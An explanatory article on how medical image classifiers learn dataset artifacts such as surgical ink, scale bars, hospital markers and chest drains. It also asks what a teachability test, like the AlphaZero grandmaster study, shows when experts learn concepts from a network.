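# Dataset artifacts that can be taught to human experts, and what a passed teachability test shows

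## Background: learning from a machine that may have learned the wrong thing

A dataset artifact is a property of images that correlates with their labels because of how people collected, selected or labelled the images. In medicine the label is usually a diagnosis, and the artifact may be a pen mark, the look of a particular scanner or a tag that one hospital puts on its films. Neural networks, the programs behind most automatic image recognition, can use such artifacts to reach a diagnosis, and so can people. This became a practical problem when researchers began teaching human experts patterns extracted from networks, because an expert who learns a pattern and then scores better seems to have learned something about the disease, even if the pattern is an artifact.

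Doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with violet surgical ink before photographing them. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer, with and without this ink. A network with European approval as a medical device mistook 17 of the harmless moles for melanoma when they had no ink and 58 when they did. The researchers suggest that ink may have appeared mostly on melanomas in the network's training images.

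Suppose a teacher studies this network's answers, notices that ink raises its melanoma scores, and teaches a trainee that ink suggests melanoma. If ink and melanoma occur together in photographs from one group of clinics, the trainee will probably do better on those photographs than before. But the ink is there because a colleague was already worried about the mole and marked it, so the lesson doesn't help a patient whose skin is unmarked.

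### How a classifier learns from labelled images

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and a neural network is one way to build one. The network turns the pixel values of an image into a score, here a probability of melanoma, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, determine what that arithmetic does. Engineers collect images, give each a label such as "melanoma" or "benign", and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. The training set for the network in the ink experiment contained more than 120,000 labelled photographs.

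The measure of disagreement between scores and labels is the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of training images and pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of image i. An image adds almost nothing to L when the network is confident and right, but a lot when it is confident and wrong. Training computes how L would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

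In an invented dataset of 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles, ink appears on 400 of the melanomas and 50 of the moles. A network that ignores the picture can do no better than give every image a 50% chance of melanoma, for a loss of 0.693. A network that responds only to ink can do better. Of the 450 inked pictures, 400 show melanoma, so its best answer for those is 89%. Of the 1,550 clean pictures, 600 show melanoma, so its best answer for those is 39%. These answers reduce the loss to 0.596. The loss formula contains only scores and labels, so training reinforces the use of ink just as it would reinforce the use of a mole's shape or colour if that gave the same reduction. Ink has then become a cue, meaning any property of an image that a person or model uses to reach an answer.

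The mole also carries information, but a model often learns to rely on the ink instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on the problem, reports that training tends to favour cues that are easier to learn or less noisy. A patch of violet ink is simple to detect, whereas the signs of an early melanoma vary from patient to patient and overlap with those of harmless moles.

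Larger datasets do not solve the problem by themselves either. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of clinical uses, points out that a large dataset can preserve systematic artifacts, and that networks may exploit them more efficiently as their capacity grows. For example, if every contributing clinic marks its suspicious moles with ink, collecting ten times as many photographs will also collect ten times as many ink marks.

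### How researchers score a classifier

A large network can memorise its training images, so good performance on them proves little. Researchers therefore test the network on held-out cases. They take these from the same collection as the training cases, usually by splitting it at random, and do not use them to adjust the weights.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels healthy. In the ink experiment, after the researchers applied the ink, sensitivity rose from 22 of the 23 melanomas to all 23, and specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

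Both rates depend on a threshold, the score above which a case counts as diseased. A lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. To compare classifiers without settling on one threshold, researchers draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every diseased case ranks above every healthy one.

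AUC depends only on how cases are ranked, so it can hide the effect of a cue like ink. If ink raises all scores by a similar amount, the order of the cases hardly changes, but many healthy ones now score above the threshold. Something close to this happened with the inked moles, where AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 while specificity fell by almost half.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing where the cases came from. An external test uses cases collected elsewhere or in another way, and its results can differ greatly from those of a test on held-out cases. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, explains why, using scanners as an example. Groups of patients differ in the severity of their cancers because they entered the collection by different routes, and different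 scanners digitised the tissue slides of different groups. A network can therefore learn to associate the look of one scanner's images with a higher or lower grade of cancer. It will then look better than it is on held-out cases that contain the same association, and perform worse on cases that don't.

However, the second collection has to differ from the first in whether doctors draw on suspicious moles. If doctors at a clinic on another continent also drew on them, the ink rule would still look sound on that clinic's photographs.

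### Shortcuts and dataset artifacts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the word "shortcut" its current meaning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use.

Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on held-out pictures, so a high score there doesn't show which one the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues tested the network on pictures that broke the link between shape and position,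 its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had used position.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data collected in a different way. Medical writers now use the word in much the same way. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, for instance, lists surgical clips, text annotations and a particular scanner's noise pattern as cues that a network might use instead of the tumour's form.

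The definition is not limited to machines. Geirhos and colleagues recount the case of laboratory rats that appeared to tell colours apart on the walls of a maze, which surprised researchers who knew that rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the different paints, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. Their other example is a student who learns a history chapter by rote and gets a good mark in a multiple-choice exam, when an essay question would have shown that he didn't understand it. Like that student, the trainee with the ink rule earns a real score that measures the wrong ability.

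A shortcut exploits an association in the data, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins for such associations. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so water in the background would predict a waterbird even in a representative set of photographs. Others come from the sampling. If a photographer's signature appears on a collection's waterbird photos but on none of its landbird photos, the signature predicts waterbirds in that collection, though the two are not linked outside it. Dataset artifacts have this second origin. Here, data are biased when an artifact and a label occur together more often in the data than they do where people will use the learned rule.

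An artifact in a collection leads to a shortcut only when a network or a person bases answers on it, and they can do that only if it leaves some trace in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents an auditing method based on this point. The method scores attributes such as a patient's age, the collection site or the model of the imaging device on utility (how well the attribute predicts the label) and detectability (how well it can be inferred from the image). Attributes that score high on both are the first candidates for closer inspection. An appointment number might predict a diagnosis very well and still be harmless to an image classifier if it can't be inferred from the image.

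Which cues count as legitimate depends on the task. In the survey's bird example, someone sorting the birds by habitat would treat the water as the relevant feature and the bird's appearance as the distraction. Nobody would dispute that ink is an illegitimate cue for melanoma. A cue that no doctor has a name for is harder to judge, because doctors can't use an existing list of medically relevant features to tell whether it is a feature of the disease or of the archive.

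### Why experts might learn from a network

Some researchers hope to find cues that have no name. A machine concept is a property that a trained network computes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. The case for teaching such concepts to experts rests on tasks where networks do better than specialists. The network in *Neurologists-level interpretable CT-based deep neural network for prediction of hemorrhagic transformation* predicts from CT scans which stroke patients will later bleed into the damaged part of the brain, and it was more accurate than the neurology specialists who took the same test. In *Automated detection of radiolucent foreign body aspiration on chest CT*, a network looked for inhaled objects that barely show on a scan. It found twice as many as three experienced radiologists did, though it also raised a few false alarms and they raised none.

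*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews networks that use the ordinary electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for structural heart disease and for illness elsewhere in the body. Conventional interpretation may miss the subtle signals involved.

If a network extracts something that specialists miss, they might be able to identify it and learn to look for it themselves. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call this "learning from the learners" and see it as a route to scientific discovery. They also warn that an explanation of what a network does can create a false sense of understanding, and they want causal analysis to help tell physical mechanisms from spurious correlations.

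In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught four chess grandmasters concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The hope is that medicine could gain in the same way, but Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to check there than in medicine. AlphaZero also learned from games with fixed rules that decided who had won, whereas a medical network usually learns from records that hospitals made for other purposes. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, these records reflect local workflows, devices and coding habits as well as the patients' illnesses.

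In a teachability test, researchers measure a learner's performance, teach the learner a concept from a machine, and then measure performance again on new cases. Suppose a group of radiologists passes such a test with a concept from a network that reads chest scans. They can apply the concept, and they now get more cases right. They may have learned a sign of disease that medicine had overlooked, or they may have learned a dataset artifact equivalent to violet ink, in a form too unfamiliar for anyone to recognise. Either lesson could have raised their scores on held-out cases from the same archive.

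## What a teachability test measures

Schut and colleagues ran their teachability test on neural networks before they ran it on grandmasters. Their method for finding concepts in AlphaZero produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied only to a single position, and they used the network test to discard most of them. The human test follows the same steps but lacks a comparison that the network test includes.

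### Finding a concept and teaching it to a network

AlphaZero picks its moves with a neural network and a search procedure. For each position, the network produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who stands better. The search uses both to explore lines of play several moves deep and chooses the most promising one. In processing a position, the network also computes long lists of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of numbers too, the concept vector v. They multiply v and the activations z entry by entry and add up the products to get a single number, v·z, which they treat as the strength of the concept in that position.

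To find v without human labels, they compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had explored and rated lower. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same point in a rejected line. They then looked for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping that sum small pushes most entries to zero, which makes for a simpler concept. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. (Read literally, a v made only of zeros would satisfy it, so a working program has to rule that out.)

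A position is a prototype of the concept if the same inequalities hold there for the same v. In one prototype, most players would press their attack by capturing a pawn near the enemy king, whereas AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, when it was already very strong, so they searched positions where the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker earlier version preferred different moves.

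Next they needed a student that could play chess but didn't know the concept. They used a saved copy of AlphaZero from partway through its training, choosing the latest copy that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student's weights until its policy on the training set came close to the teacher's. Then they measured how often the two networks favoured the same move on the test set:

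overlap(πₛ, πₜ) = (1/|X_test|) × Σ 1[argmax πₛ(xᵢ) = argmax πₜ(xᵢ)]

In this formula, πₛ and πₜ are the policies of the student and the teacher, and X_test is the set of held-out prototypes xᵢ. "Argmax" gives the move with the highest probability, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two moves are the same and 0 if they differ. If the two networks' top moves matched on 6 of 40 held-out prototypes before the lesson and on 18 after it, the overlap would rise from 0.15 to 0.45.

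A weak player who studies with a strong one will probably improve no matter what they study, so a rise in overlap doesn't show that the student learned the concept. Schut and colleagues therefore taught other students with random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on held-out prototypes of the concept than those taught the concept. The concept-taught students also did better on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have taught them some general chess too.

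This procedure eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A further filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because AlphaZero's games didn't represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

### The test with grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In phase 1, each player spent two hours on puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they spent an hour going over the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they spent another two hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and the concepts had no names, so the players had to work out from the examples what the puzzles had in common.

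The preprint puts the total at 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which evidently counts the phase 2 repeats. Each player therefore met only 24 to 32 different positions. These are the scores, with the counts from the 2025 version:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
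| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gave only percentages. Its final score for the fourth player was 44%, which matches 7 out of 16. The 2025 paper gives 7 out of 15 but still lists this player's improvement as 6 points. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

Schut and colleagues also break the results down by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that standard error looks too small. With those rises and falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. A gain of that size may well be more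 than luck, but the 13 results come from only four people, so they aren't independent.

In this study, the correct move was the one AlphaZero chose. Schut and colleagues report that they gave no credit to a player who found that move but gave the wrong reasons for it, or who discussed it and then chose another. They did not remove positions that had several good moves. In one puzzle AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, and a grandmaster objected that other moves also held the draw while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move", but a player who acted on that opinion would have lost a point.

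The phase 3 puzzles also differed from the phase 1 puzzles, so that players couldn't answer from memory. Puzzles were assigned to phases at random, so nobody could save the easy ones for the end. But with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other by chance.

A more serious weakness is that the study had no untaught group. By phase 3 the players had spent three hours on puzzles whose answers were often strange, and they may simply have started to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the 2025 paper, but they think players this strong are less prone to it than others because they look for unobvious moves all the time. They could have checked by giving some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games in phase 2, as they had done with the student networks, although with only four players the comparison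 group would have been tiny.

Schut and colleagues are also more cautious in other ways in the published version. They write that the results "suggest" an improvement, where the preprint said "show", and they ask readers to treat the human study only as a proof of concept. In an abstract they posted for the published version, they call the study "preliminary".

### Scoring a learner against the machine

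*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of what it means to learn a machine concept. The paper is about large language models, which are networks that produce text. It defines a concept as a function f that assigns a value c = f(x, y) to each pair of model input x and output y. If the function depends on the model, it is a machine concept. It can be as familiar as "the model refuses to answer" or as obscure as "neuron 1383 fires".

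To test whether someone has understood the concept, researchers show them x, and perhaps y, for new cases and ask them to guess the value of c. The score is the share of cases where the guess ĉ equals c. Experiments in which people predict how a classifier will label an image use the same kind of score. When researchers can't query f, they don't have the true c, so Kim and colleagues instead measure performance on a larger task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

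The grandmasters' test falls somewhere between these two measures. The grandmasters had to find a move and were not asked whether a concept was present in the position. AlphaZero's move depends on everything it computes about a position, including many things unrelated to the concept, so a grandmaster could recognise the concept perfectly and still miss the move because of a tactical detail.

These tests share a structure, and writing it out shows where they differ. Let h(xᵢ) be the learner's answer to case i, and let k(xᵢ) be the answer that counts as correct. The learner's score on n cases is

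Aₖ(h) = (1/n) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) = k(xᵢ)]

and the gain from teaching is

Gₖ = Aₖ(h after teaching, on new cases) − Aₖ(h before teaching)

A learner passes if Gₖ is larger than chance would explain. If there is a comparison group, its gain must be subtracted first, because practice and familiarity with the task would have raised the score anyway. Schut and colleagues' overlap is the special case where h is the student's favourite move and k is the teacher's.

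The subscript k stands for the answer key that researchers score the learner's answers against. The key might be the machine's output, the dataset's label or an independent finding, and the same lesson can produce a different gain under each.

### What a pass means under each answer key

In the invented collection from the background section, ink appears on 400 of 1,000 melanomas and 50 of 1,000 harmless moles. Suppose that a network trained on these photographs calls a mole melanoma exactly when it detects ink. A trainee who starts out guessing learns to do the same.

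If the answer key is the network's output, the trainee goes from 50% to a perfect score. This shows that the trainee can reproduce what the network does, which is an achievement if the aim is to understand the network. The score doesn't measure how well the trainee recognizes melanoma. Testing on photographs from another clinic with the same kind of answer key wouldn't expose the artifact, because the network would still respond to ink and the trainee would still agree with it.

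If the answer key is the dataset's labels, the trainee gets the 400 inked melanomas and the 950 clean moles right, or 1,350 of 2,000 cases (67.5%). The trainee would score about the same on held-out cases from the same collection. Passing this test shows that the concept helps predict the labels in photographs collected like these. Agreement with the network can't show this, because the network may be wrong. A trainee scored against the labels would lose points for copying the network's mistakes.

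Agreement with a network puts upper and lower limits on a trainee's accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers, the network matches the labels on 90% of cases, and the trainee matches the network on 80%. The trainee's accuracy is 90% if the disagreements include every case the network gets wrong. It is 70% if the trainee copies all of the network's mistakes and disagrees only where the network is right. In general, if the network's accuracy is a and the agreement is b, and both are above one half, the trainee's accuracy lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. If a lesson raises agreement from 80% to 85%, the possible range moves from 70–90% to 75–95%. Because these ranges overlap, the trainee's accuracy could have risen or fallen.

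*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a user study in which some participants could change the values of the concepts a model used and see how its answer changed. These interventions brought people's answers closer to the model's, but did not produce a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and sometimes led people to trust the model too much. The participants had the model's help while they worked, so the study didn't test what they had learned from it. But it does show that researchers who measure only agreement with the model can't assume that accuracy has improved too.

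An independent finding is one that researchers establish without using the network or the process that produced the labels. For a medical image, it might be a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict from tissue slides which patients would die of their bowel cancer. On two further sets of patients, its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69. They then looked for features that people could interpret and found one they named the tumor adipose feature ("adipose" refers to fat tissue). *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes a follow-up study with pathologists, which showed that people could learn the feature.

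This is close to the case imagined at the end of the background section, in which specialists learn a new sign from a network. The network's labels were survival outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's reading of the slide. But showing that pathologists can recognise the feature doesn't show that their readings predict survival. Testing that would require comparing their readings with what happened to the patients. The SARIFA review adds some support, because it describes a very similar feature that was found with an ordinary microscope. That feature is direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells, with no other tissue in between, and the review reports that it helps to predict how patients will fare.

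Outside medicine, an independent check can be much easier to find. In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a network that solves Boolean satisfiability problems, which require setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a set holds. One concept they found in the network was "support". A variable supports a condition if it is the only one making that condition true. They rewrote a step of WalkSAT, a standard algorithm for these problems, to use a concept from the network, and the algorithm then reached solutions about 1.5 times as fast. Anyone can check a solution by putting the values into the conditions. If the concept had been a quirk of the network, there would have been no reason to expect it to speed up a different algorithm.

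An independent finding can show that a label was unreliable. In the ink example, suppose that the doctors who drew on the moles also supplied the labels, and that they tended to label a mole melanoma once they had marked it. Biopsies later show that 150 of the 400 inked "melanomas" were harmless, and that all the other labels were right. The ink rule now gets 250 inked melanomas and 950 clean moles right, or 60% of the total, while calling every mole harmless would be right 57.5% of the time. Most of what the trainee seemed to have learned about melanoma was therefore about how the doctors labelled moles.

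However, the ink rule still does slightly better than guessing. In this example, 56% of the inked moles are melanomas according to the biopsies, against 39% of the clean ones, because the doctors' suspicions were right more often than not. If the original labels had come from biopsies, they would have matched the independent findings, and the trainee would have kept the 67.5% score. So a pass with an independent answer key shows that the concept is correlated with the disease in the cases tested. It doesn't show that the correlation would survive if doctors stopped drawing on suspicious moles, because a better answer key corrects the labels but doesn't change how people collected the photographs.

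By this classification, the grandmasters' test used the machine's output as its answer key. AlphaZero may be strong enough for its moves to be a good answer key, but the grandmasters' scores can't show whether it is, because they measure agreement with AlphaZero, not results in games.

### Applying a concept, describing it and improving at the task

"Learn" can refer to several abilities, and a person can have one without the others. They may be able to apply a concept, meaning they give the right answer on new cases where it matters. They may also be able to describe it, or get better at the task as a whole.

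Schut and colleagues deliberately taught the grandmasters by example alone, without describing the concepts, and their attempts to put the concepts into words are tentative. They describe one as a plan that uses the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, and warn that such explanations may not capture all of it. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. This is some evidence that the grandmaster could apply the concept, but a strong player could have found those two moves without grasping what the puzzles had in common.

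Players also sometimes failed to apply an idea they apparently understood. Schut and colleagues report that in phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, and suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. One grandmaster found the right move in phase 1, explained the general plan well after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and then missed the corresponding move in phase 3.

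Experts can improve at the task without learning a new concept. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, a chess blogger argues that strong players often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further down the line. If so, the grandmasters' errors in phase 1 may have had more to do with calculation than with missing concepts, and a higher score in phase 3 could mean that they calculated more carefully or considered odd-looking moves for longer. The study's design doesn't rule this out. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped here too, because those players would have had the same encouragement to calculate.

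Conversely, a radiologist might learn to recognise a machine concept on every scan without getting better at diagnosis, because the concept duplicates something radiologists already look for. The radiologist's score for predicting the concept would rise while the score for diagnosis stayed the same, so both are worth measuring.

In the ink example, being able to describe the rule does not raise the trainee's score, but it would matter most to a supervisor. If a trainee says "I look for violet ink", the supervisor will immediately explain what is wrong with that. A trainee who learned the same habit from a few hundred examples, and can only say that some moles look worse than others, may get the same score and never be corrected.

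## How ink, scanner marks and hospital tags come to predict disease

A supervisor can correct a trainee who looks for violet ink because everyone in the clinic knows how the ink got there. The origins of most artifacts are less obvious, and researchers have usually worked them out only after a network had learned to use the artifact. These origins matter because they determine when an artifact will stop predicting the diagnosis. Ink stops predicting melanoma when doctors change how they mark moles, and a hospital's tag stops predicting pneumonia once all the films come from one hospital.

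### Marks of an earlier suspicion

The ink experiment described in the background section compared each lesion with itself, with and without ink, so the 41 extra false alarms in the inked set can't have come from differences between patients. Chance is also unlikely to explain them, since the 95% confidence interval for specificity was 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* also tested the network on photographs cropped to the lesion, which removed the ink. The network then caught all 23 melanomas and raised 3 false alarms, compared with 17 on unmarked skin. Other features around the moles had probably misled the network too, but cropping also makes a mole fill more of the picture, which may have helped by itself. Heat maps, which shade each part of an image by its influence on the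 score, also linked the false alarms to the ink.

None of this shows why the network responds to ink. The researchers suggest that ink appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images, which is plausible because doctors mark the moles that worry them. But violet ink may also resemble the blue-grey pigment of some melanomas, so a network might respond to it even if none of its training images contained ink. Counting the inked photographs among the 120,000 training images would help decide between these explanations.

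If the researchers are right, the network was credited with a judgement that a doctor had already made. In that case, the ink rule fails on unmarked skin, and it also fails at a clinic that marks every mole before photographing it, because it would flag every patient.

Scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many skin photographs, can cause even larger errors. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added six different scale bars, one at a time, to pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the commercial network they tested had a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars lowered this to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network called every harmless mole a melanoma, yet it missed at least one of the 23 melanomas with every bar. With one bar the AUC fell to 0.520,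 hardly better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem. The AUC for the inked photographs had stayed at 0.922.

A scale bar may appear in an image because a doctor measured a mole that looked worrying. The bar would then reflect the doctor's suspicion, as ink does. Or the bar may come from the camera that a particular clinic uses, in which case it would predict melanoma only to the extent that the clinic sees more melanomas than others do.

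### Hospitals with different patients

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a network can gain by recognising where an image comes from. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. According to the labels, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a hospital network in Indiana.

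A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out films from both. Zech and colleagues then scored a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

A short calculation shows how a rule this crude can score so well. For a cue that is either present or absent, let p be the share of diseased cases that have it and q the share of healthy cases that have it. A randomly chosen diseased case outranks a randomly chosen healthy one with probability p(1 − q), and the two tie with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Counting ties as half gives

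AUC = ½ + ½(p − q)

Based on the overall rates of pneumonia, about 92% of the pneumonia films in the test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other films. With that difference of 0.72, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.86.

A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart, and that turned out to be easy. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the source of a film, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. It responded strongly to the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show which side is left or right, and which often differ between hospitals. Covering the markers would probably not have hidden the source, however. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions pointed to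 the NIH with at least 95% certainty. (The network's score for a region also draws on the area around it, so the traces may be less widespread than this suggests.)

To find out whether pneumonia networks really use the hospital, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients. Half of each group came from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and 5% of each group had pneumonia. Only the division of the pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. In this table, the formula above supplies the second column and the measured results fill the last two:

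| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on held-out films | Network's AUC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unevenly pneumonia was divided between the hospitals, the better the networks did on held-out films, whichever hospital had more of it. This gain did not carry over to the Indiana films, where the networks trained on uneven data scored lower than the one trained on balanced data. The lower scores are less certain than the lack of gain, because the Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

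The advantage also disappears when the same films are split by hospital. The network scored 0.931 on the mixed films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Within one hospital, every film has the same source, so the source can't help to rank them.

Even within a single hospital, X-rays can differ by department. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the films by hand.

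Part of the difference between the hospitals reflected real illness. Most of the Mount Sinai films showed inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana films all showed outpatients. The labels also contributed, because the software Zech and colleagues used on Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. This was a looser standard than the other two collections used. The hospital's tag therefore predicted both sicker patients and looser labeling, and a learner scored against these labels would earn points for both.

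### Treatment that shows in the picture

Some artifacts are the same in every hospital. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and they may take more X-rays while the drain is in place. If those X-rays are still labeled "pneumothorax", the drain predicts the label, even though doctors inserted it after making the diagnosis.

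Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, discovered this effect by studying the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Another check of the test films showed that 80% of the pneumothoraces did have one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

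The overall AUC of about 0.87 had concealed the difference. (That figure is itself a little puzzling. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had compared both groups with the same healthy films, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two, or about 0.91. The comparisons probably differed in some way, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups within a labelled class that can affect a network's performance. Here the network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are being treated.

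The gap doesn't prove that the network looked for drains, because doctors may leave a small pneumothorax without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. Later work makes it unlikely that size is the whole explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a network's confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was present, even in films labelled as free of pneumothorax. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported that performance fell on both the NIH collection and CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, when films with drains were excluded.

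Because drains are a common treatment, a network that relies on them may also do well on films from a hospital outside its training data. Zech and colleagues warn that models of this kind may generalise well and still have limited clinical use. Drains are not a reliable sign of disease earlier in a patient's care. In an emergency department, the network might label a sick patient healthy because no one has inserted a drain yet.

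Signs of treatment can be legitimate evidence, depending on the question. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network to sort X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.98 on films that showed metal hardware, against 0.91 overall. Hardware is a good reason to call a film abnormal if "abnormal" means anything a radiologist ought to mention, but a bad one if the task is to find new fractures.

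### Sick and healthy cases from different archives

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way to see what networks learn from it. Their 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific publications, and the negative images came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 films.

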